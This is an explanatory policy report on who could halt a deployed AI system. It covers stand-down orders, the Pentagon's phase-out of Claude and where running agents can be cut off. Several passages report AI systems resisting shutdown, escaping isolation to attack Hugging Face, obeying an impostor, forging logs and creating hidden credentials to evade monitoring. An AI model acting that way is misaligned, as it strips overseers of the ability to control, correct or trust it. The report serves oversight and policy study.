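# The absence of a single authority able to halt civilian AI

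## What halting civilian AI would mean

Hospitals, banks, electric utilities and software firms use artificial intelligence (AI) that another company often built and runs for them. Halting a widely used model that proved dangerous would mean ordering all of them to stop using it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, found that no law or executive order written for AI in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. Officials can still use older powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two models from the AI company Anthropic, which then withdrew them from every customer. But that directive applied to one company and was much narrower than an order that every hospital and bank must obey.

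### Four meanings of "stopping"

People who talk of stopping AI may have any of four acts in mind, and the acts have little in common beyond the word.

Pausing development means laboratories stop training new models or train them more slowly. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about this. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on what models can do. Perez points out that such proposals do not cover how to stop a system that is already running.

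Withholding a release keeps a finished model from the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, at the government's request and under protest. Nobody depends on the model yet, so the delay costs the company money but doesn't take away anything a hospital already had.

Withdrawing a product from sale means the seller stops offering it, but with ordinary goods, buyers keep the units already sold. A carmaker can stop selling a model while a million of those cars stay on the road.

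Halting means making an AI system that is already in use stop operating. For example, a bank's fraud filter stops scoring payments, or a hospital's scheduling tool shuts down while patients are waiting. The afternoon emergency calls for halting, which is the hardest of the four acts to carry out because other people's work already depends on the system.

Withdrawing a model can halt its use. Most customers of a commercial model send requests to servers that the provider controls and never hold a copy, so their requests fail once the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic's withdrawal in June worked as a halt for that reason. Where customers hold their own copies, withdrawal does not by itself stop them from running the model.

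### The chain behind a deployed model

A hospital or bank that uses AI is often the last in a chain of companies. The model provider trains the model and usually serves it to customers. A cloud provider owns the data centres used for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. A software vendor builds the model into a product, such as a system for patient records or loan applications. The organisation that uses the product, here the hospital or bank, is the deployer. One company may have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models and also rents out data centres. Some deployers build their own systems and skip most of the chain.

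Many American hospitals use *predictive AI*, software that estimates, for instance, which inpatients are likely to deteriorate. Of the hospitals that used it in 2024, 80% had models from the vendor of their electronic records, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, a digest of federal data in Becker's Hospital Review. Among the leading records vendor's customers, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. A halt addressed to that vendor would therefore affect many wards at once. An order addressed to Anthropic or OpenAI might affect none of these tools, since records vendors develop their own predictive models.

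Someone can interrupt the running system at each link in the chain, but a different party controls each one. Perez describes the result for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps through software tools with little human supervision. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop all of it. A deployer also may not know what it is running. In a British survey of financial firms, 34% of respondents cited poor visibility into outside suppliers' AI as a constraint on using it. If a bank in that position were told to stop using a certain model, it would first have to ask its vendors whether it was using that model.

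The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot halt. Requests to these copies don't have to pass through the developer's servers, so it has nothing to switch off and no list of users to notify. It can take the files off its website, but this doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND add in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that outsiders can modify these models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect. An order to halt an open-weight model has to go to whoever runs each copy or to the cloud company that rents them the machines. A copy on a private computer in another country may be out of reach.

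### How widely finance, health and electricity use AI

The reach of a halt would depend on how widely AI is used. The broadest available figures are American. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of all businesses reported using AI in some business function as of early May 2026. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. These percentages count all businesses equally, regardless of size. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), puts use over the preceding winter at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

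Finance has the best data, most of it British. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, of 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that the samples differ from year to year. Worldwide the share is above 80%, according to Retail Banker International's coverage of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. The same research found that 48% of 130 regulatory authorities were still only exploring AI for their own work or had not engaged with it. The gap between these adoption rates and the American 33.9% probably reflects who answered more than any difference between countries.

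The effect of a halt depends at least as much on what the systems do as on how many firms have them. Of the 105 British firms that answered detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then make. About 46% had agents that execute actions within fixed rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. For most of these firms, the first effect of losing their agents would be slower work by staff rather than stalled payments. However, these figures exclude older kinds of AI, so they don't show what a bank would lose if every model were switched off.

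In the latest federal count, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025). The share was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Generative AI, which writes text, was less common. TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI* reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had a generative AI tool in their records software that year. The only figures for 2026 come from market research. Eliciting Insights polled executives of 120 health systems and found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. That 59% is lower than the federal figure for the year before, so the two surveys do not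 count the same thing and their figures don't form a trend.

The evidence is thinnest for electricity. In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities. *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*, in T&D World, reports that all 60 were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% agents. These figures count a trial in one office the same as full operation, and they exclude publicly owned utilities and cooperatives. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages. Verdantix's *Market Insight: AI In Grid Operations* likewise describes AI spreading in forecasting and planning, while real-time autonomous control of the grid remains limited. A halt would take tools away from control-room operators, but they would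 still be running the grid themselves.

### Three emergencies that call for different halts

"The model proved dangerous" could describe several situations, and a halt that suits one of them may be useless in another.

A common-mode failure is one defect that makes many separate systems fail together because they share a component. Suppose a provider ships an update that misreads dosages and account balances in some rare format, and every product built on the model starts making the same mistake that morning. The sensible halt is to suspend only the faulty version and restore the previous one, which the provider can do alone if the model runs on its own servers. Noticing the defect is harder, since each deployer sees only its own few errors. DIGIT reports that in British finance, outside suppliers account for 53% of the AI systems that firms class as highly material, up from 35% in 2024,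 and three companies hold 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. These figures are good evidence that one outage would affect many firms, but weaker evidence that the firms share the same model, because one cloud can host hundreds of models.

In misuse, by contrast, the system works as its makers intended, but a person uses it to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Switching off the hospital's scheduling tool would not stop an attacker with a separate account. The halt has to target the user, by closing the account or blocking a type of request. It stays narrow only if the provider can tell its users apart. Anthropic's withdrawal in June became general because the company could not sort its customers by nationality. In the British survey of financial firms, 57% rated the current risk of someone exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and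 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years.

Loss of control is the emergency in which the AI system itself is the source of the harm. Somani and colleagues define it as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It drew twelve scenarios from them and sorted these by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. In the mildest category, *deviation*, the damage stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.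 A national halting authority, meaning a person or body whose order to halt is legally binding, would matter most in the bounded cases. The operator on the spot can usually deal with a deviation, and an authority could help with strict loss of control only by acting before it begins, because by definition it cannot be halted afterwards.

The AI system itself may also resist a halt. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. To finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. These tests show that the behaviour is possible but, as Perez concedes, are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. At least one case has had a real victim. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under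 test, which the company had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Hugging Face detected and stopped that intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Whoever has to order a halt may know just as little in the first hours. They may be unable to tell misuse from loss of control, and so not know whether to cut off a user, a model or a network connection.

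### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that stopping something dangerous requires both a kill switch, which lawmakers often picture as the answer, and rules about who presses it and when. In Perez's view, any arrangement for stopping has to specify what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. Perez compares these requirements for older machinery and for AI agents.

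| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted | The whole machine, at once | The process, in stages; an abrupt stop is itself hazardous | A train, with effects on the trains around it | Parts of the system, at several sites; the rest may run on |
| Who may order it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can also trigger a stop | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
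| What evidence justifies it | A visible hazard | Thresholds in standards and licences | Triggers in the rulebook for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement, on evidence the system can corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and railway staff's | Fragments held by developer, deployer and user |

The technical question covers whether a halt is possible, how fast it would work, and what side effects it would have. For agents, Perez distinguishes the model from the program around it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account carries it out. Telling the model to stop is therefore unreliable, while revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connection works whatever the model produces.

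Authority over a halt can fail because nobody has the right to order one, or because a system obeys someone who has no such right. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A national halt order would need some proof that it was genuine.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an official must choose between acting on suspicion and waiting for damage. The June dispute centred on whose knowledge counts. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a known way around the models' safeguards was, and no neutral body could settle the disagreement.

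Perez's main worry is that, with AI agents, legal power, technical access and early knowledge of a problem may belong to different people. The official with the legal power to halt a system may have no technical means of doing so. The employee who first sees it misbehave may have neither the power nor the access, and the company that has both may be making money while the system runs.

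## How a military stand-down order reaches AI systems

A *stand-down* is a military order to stop an activity, or to stop using a type of equipment, until further notice. The commander who issues it also commands the people who will switch the equipment off, so armed forces combine the legal power and the technical access that Perez feared would be split in civilian AI.

### From headquarters to the unit

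In the United States, orders about operations pass from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, who direct forces in a region or for a function such as cyber warfare. Orders about equipment and maintenance pass through the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to their own commands. A commander at any level can stop what the units below are doing, and a superior can widen or cancel the order. For aircraft, a technical authority also certifies each type as safe to fly. If it withdraws that clearance, the aircraft stay on the ground even if a local commander wants to fly them.

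Each headquarters passes the order to those below it, often adding its own instructions. The Army's standard format for a written order includes an instruction to acknowledge it. Service members who fail to obey a lawful order commit an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Superiors check compliance in different ways depending on the equipment. For example, a Navy squadron records in an aircraft's logbook that it has carried out a technical directive, so an inspector can check each aircraft individually. Units resume using the equipment when someone with the authority lifts the order, sometimes in stages.

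### The V-22 grounding

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. On 29 November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Yakushima in Japan, killing eight airmen. On 6 December, the preliminary investigation suggested that a part had failed. Air Force Special Operations Command grounded its own Ospreys, and Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) then grounded all V-22s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Clears V-22 to Start Flying Again After Three-Month Grounding*, the two orders grounded more than 400 aircraft. NAVAIR could ground aircraft across three services because it manages the whole V-22 fleet, as Rosenberg (2024) notes.

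NAVAIR (2024) lifted the grounding at 7 a.m. on 8 March 2024, after 93 days. According to DefenseMirror's *U.S. Naval Air Systems Command Lift V-22 Osprey Grounding* (2024), the clearance came with changes to maintenance and procedures, and each service then followed its own plan for returning to flight, so crews didn't all take off that morning. In a statement published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Marine Corps' head of aviation gave the airworthiness authority's clearance as the first reason for flying again. The decision to ground the aircraft took a week, the grounding took effect on a single date, and lifting it took three months.

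NAVAIR suspended flights again for 14 days in December 2024. Rosenberg reports in *NAVAIR clears V-22s for return to flight following proprotor gearbox inspections* that NAVAIR then sorted the aircraft by gearbox hours. Those with older gearboxes could fly under the March clearance, while those with newer ones needed an inspection first. NAVAIR could divide the fleet only because someone had recorded the hours on each gearbox.

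A language model is harder to halt than an Osprey aircraft, which has a serial number and can't fly without its crew. The model may be running inside a dozen other products, some of which belong to contractors.

### What US policy requires

The main rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own are in DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Uncrewed weapons meant to attack only targets that a person has selected must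 not choose new targets when they lose contact with their operators.

These are mostly design and testing requirements. They make it likely that each weapon has an off switch and that its operator knows how to use it, but they don't create a channel through which an official in Washington could switch off every copy at once. The department would rely on the ordinary chain of command for that.

Much military AI is not a weapon, and the directive does not govern software that only summarises intelligence. The ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 do cover such software. One of them, *governable*, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but it does not specify who must order this or how quickly. The principle may also have less influence than it did. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum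 whose section on responsible AI was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the department already applies a standard of meaningful human control, "albeit in a disjointed form". DiNapoli also finds a regulatory gap in target development, the work of finding and assessing possible targets before anyone decides to strike. Commercial language models had come close to that work by 2026.

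### Where the order may not arrive, or may cost too much

An order to stop has to reach the system or its operator. In a paper on AI in warfare, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jammed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a machine that needs instructions is useless on a jammed battlefield. But jamming also leaves people no way to recall an autonomous weapon. The weapons a commander might most urgently want to stop may therefore be the ones built to work without communications. Directive 3000.09 addresses this by limiting the time and area of operation, so that the halt is planned before launch.

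Commanders also delegate authority beforehand. The paper cites the Phalanx gun on warships, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile battery, which can engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. Crews use these automatic modes because an incoming missile may leave no time to ask for permission. To withdraw the permission, a commander must reach every crew that holds it, and a crew that complies has less protection against the next missile. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

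American stand-down orders don't bind allies. Japan, which also flies the V-22, suspended its Ospreys the day after the 2023 crash, six days before NAVAIR acted, but it was not obliged to. Contractors are outside the chain of command, but their contracts give them obligations to the Pentagon. Two questions became practical in 2026: how well the Pentagon can make contractors stop using a model, and what happens when troops are relying on that model in a war.

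### The order to remove Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A source told CBS that Claude was used mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports. The military was using Claude in the war on Iran.

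The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to drop its contract restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers open to spying or sabotage, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

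Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, but the same statement allowed a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced the designation shortly after the deadline passed. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* quotes his declaration that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. But he also said Anthropic would continue to provide its services to the department.

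Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 5 March the Pentagon said it had informed Anthropic of it, as Toropin (2026) reported. The next day the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. They were to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

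The deadline then slipped, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). It was originally 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, and became 2 September under Davies' memo. On 2 April Davies signed an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the date to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory sent contractors a notice to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but the order took more than four months to reach any that hadn't.

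The military kept using Anthropic's products while it moved away from them. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off those products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the transition of classified systems was about 90% complete. It also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is the intelligence and targeting system, built with the software company Palantir, through which the military used Claude.

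On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the BBC reported that the Pentagon was ending its use of Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying the change had no operational impact. Michael said troops preferred the newer models. Both men had an interest in the replacement going well, and no independent measure of its effect has appeared.

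### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court was unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

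In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The ruling struck down the designation under one statute, blocked the President's government-wide ban and blocked Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic. It left the department free to choose another vendor, so it didn't require anyone to keep using Claude.

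The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

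Lin's ruling also established that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off for the military. The government had first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment, but it later abandoned the claim. Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was a contractual limit. Unlike in the June withdrawal, the military and its suppliers had to remove Claude themselves.

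### How fast the Pentagon could have stopped

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude without losing the functions it performed, so that figure is a poor estimate of how fast the department could switch off a model in an emergency. The replacement followed a contract dispute rather than a malfunction, and nobody appears to have tried cutting off all access on a single day. A commander who learned that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports would presumably have acted sooner.

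But Davies' memo had warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", and the military kept using the model in a war. Perhaps officials didn't believe the warning. Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, which suggests they didn't. Or they may have believed it but thought that stopping at once would be worse. Michael has since called it a mistake to rely solely on one model. With a second model already installed on the classified networks, the department could have stopped sooner and with less disruption.

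### One superior, a duty to obey and an inventory

The Pentagon had a single lawful superior in Hegseth, who could bind every military command with one decision, and one official controlled the exemptions. Civilian users of AI have no such superior. Hegseth had less authority outside the department. The attempt to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic was soon narrowed to their defence work, and Lin later blocked the original order altogether.

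Military units seem to have fulfilled their duty to obey, since no report describes one refusing to give up Claude. The delays Breaking Defense reported came from headquarters drafting their own versions of the order and from Davies restarting the countdown. Contractors' nearest equivalent to the duty to obey was a duty to certify compliance, and that certification is only as reliable as a company's knowledge of its own software.

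The military had a much less complete inventory of where it used Claude than of its Ospreys. NAVAIR knew how many Ospreys it was grounding, and a year later it could sort them by gearbox hours. To find out where Claude was used, the Air Force's laboratory had to ask contractors to fill in an online form. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. The Star's report also raised the problem of open-source code that originated with the company. Hospitals and banks have the same trouble finding out which models they use, and no single official can require all of them to answer by 1 August.

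## Where a running AI system can be cut off, and who controls each point

Perez lists six points at which someone can interrupt a running AI agent: the model, the interfaces that connect the agent's program to outside tools, the machines that host the program, the machines that host the model, the processors inside both sets of machines, and the electricity that powers them.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. A software vendor built it and sells it to 40 hospitals. The agent's program runs on servers the vendor rents from a cloud company. For each decision, the program sends a request to a language model on the model provider's own servers. The program also holds passwords for the hospital's records system and text-messaging service, so it can move an operation and tell the patient. One morning it starts postponing urgent operations by several weeks.

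### The model and its tools

The model provider can stop the model from producing new output. It could refuse all requests from the vendor's account, which would affect all 40 hospitals, or withdraw that version of the model, which would also affect every other customer. It probably couldn't cut off only one hospital unless the vendor labels each request with the hospital's name.

The program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued. If the model has just told it to postpone 30 operations, the program can finish the list after the model stops responding. The program also keeps running. If the vendor has set up a second provider's model as a backup, the agent may continue with that model, and the fault may or may not persist.

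The deployer usually controls the interfaces. The hospital can cancel the agent's password for the records system, and the agent can then no longer move any operation there. The hospital doesn't need anyone's permission, and no other customer loses anything. But the fault continues at the other 39 hospitals, which may not have noticed it yet.

Perez warns that a program cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another or find a different route. The scheduling agent might still text patients new dates that no longer match the records. To prevent that, the hospital has to cancel every password the agent holds, which requires a complete list of them. The hospital also has to own the accounts. If the agent sends texts through the vendor's messaging account, only the vendor or the messaging company can close that account.

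### Two sets of servers

Either the vendor or the cloud company that owns the machine can shut down the server running the agent's program, which stops the program from sending further instructions. If all 40 hospitals share one copy of the program, they all lose their scheduling at once. The vendor can stop the program for just one hospital if each has its own copy.

The cloud company is less able to be selective. It rents out machines and may not know that one of them is scheduling surgery, so it might have to suspend the vendor's whole account, including any other products the vendor runs there. Even then, the vendor could restart the program on another company's servers, so the halt lasts only if the vendor cooperates. The model remains available to everyone else.

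The model provider can also shut down the servers that run the model. Unlike refusing one account, this cuts off every customer whose requests go to those servers, including banks, software firms and hospitals. The agent's program keeps running, and instructions it has already sent to other software may still take effect.

The company that trained the model doesn't always control these servers. Anthropic, for example, could not have switched off the military's copies of Claude. A developer also can't switch off a model that a hospital or vendor runs on its own machines.

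### Processors and electricity

Perez names chip makers and regulators as the parties that typically control the processors, but both have little power over a chip already in a data centre. Export controls govern who may acquire a processor, not how it operates afterwards. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone renews a built-in licence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-based controls on how chips are used its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that they lack even functional prototypes.

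For now, the company running the data centre has the most practical control over its processors. That control would be of little use to the hospital, because a large provider's processors handle requests from many customers and no chip is dedicated to the scheduling agent. Disconnecting a chip would probably slow the service a little for everybody without stopping the agent.

A utility or the data centre's operator can cut the electricity. Doing so where the model runs cuts off every customer served from that site, while doing so where the vendor's program runs also stops the programs of unrelated companies. The model and the program may be in different buildings on different grids, so a power cut at one may leave the other running. A sudden cut can also corrupt the logs investigators would need to work out what the agent did.

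The hospital would need those logs because none of these interruptions restores the original dates of the postponed operations. Messages already sent, payments made and records changed remain after the agent stops, and Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Even if staff halted the agent within an hour, they could still need days to find the patients whose dates it had moved.

These six points may not be the only ones. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they could alter although OpenAI had intended it to be read-only. Perez treats that channel as another possible point of interruption, and none of the forty legal and voluntary instruments surveyed in the article covers it. Closing the channel would have made it harder for the agents to work together, but each could have kept running.

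### Narrow and broad interruptions

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on 12 November 2026, describes a similar scheme. Its *intervention levels* run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", meaning whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown. This need not be the company that developed or owns the technology.

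CSET's scheme includes the network, which Perez leaves out of the six points. It also separates the level at which an interruption happens from how much it cuts off. An operator can block one internet address or disconnect many at the network level, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre at the infrastructure level. The hospital could itself block the address of the vendor's server, a narrow network interruption that would leave the other 39 hospitals connected.

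Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different interruptions. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can restrict that person's access or block the address the requests come from. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader interruptions at once, involving more companies.

Before ordering anything, an official would have to find out where the incident originates and where to cut off the system to end it with the least disruption. The official would also need to know who controls that point, how to contact them and how to check that the cutoff worked. This is difficult even with the scheduling agent, because the hospital has the vendor's telephone number but may not know which cloud company or model the vendor uses.

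AI companies are trying to automate some of this for their own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), they can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many machines and can't be shut off at a single point. The companies are therefore experimenting with layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures should work best on agents that OpenAI runs itself. They could cut off a vendor's access to an OpenAI model, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the vendor's program or cancel a hospital's passwords.

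### The Brown University study of cutting power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a running AI system quickly. Cutting the power might otherwise offer a way around these divided controls, because every server needs electricity. The paper deals with sites where advanced models are in use rather than in training. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

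The white paper lists the possible responses to loss of control in order of escalation, with cutting power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no person knows about |
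| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchange points, the data centre's landlord | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested, ill-suited or both |
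| 6 | Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Colgan and colleagues see signs that the first two rungs are already weak. Agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and some have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Officials would consider cutting power only if earlier steps had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system was acting on its own. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues caution that simultaneous failures would not be a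 coincidence. Multiplying the separate odds of each failure could therefore make the danger seem much smaller than it is.

The scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilisational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model for private use and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity at a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines.

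Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the organisations can respond. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list to revoke. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has falsified the logs.

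In the hospital example, the model provider could stop answering requests. The developer in this scenario can't, because the requests go to machines the firm leases. Only the firm and the companies that supply its building, network and electricity could cut the system off, and the firm doesn't know it has a problem.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The obstacles include the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the data centre, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They think that if the private companies won't act, the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best.

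There is good evidence that data centres can run on backup power. In two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to backup generators during a heatwave, to free electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some data centres also generate their own power, and not only for emergencies. Dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of SpaceXAI's data centre, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

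To black out a site with its own generators, someone has to stop the generators as well as cut the grid supply. This requires either the operator's cooperation or entering the building over the operator's objections. An operator willing to turn off the generators could turn off the servers instead. Cutting the grid supply is therefore least useful when the operator refuses to help, which is when officials would most want to use it.

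The analysis also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere, though Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

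### How much a few companies could stop

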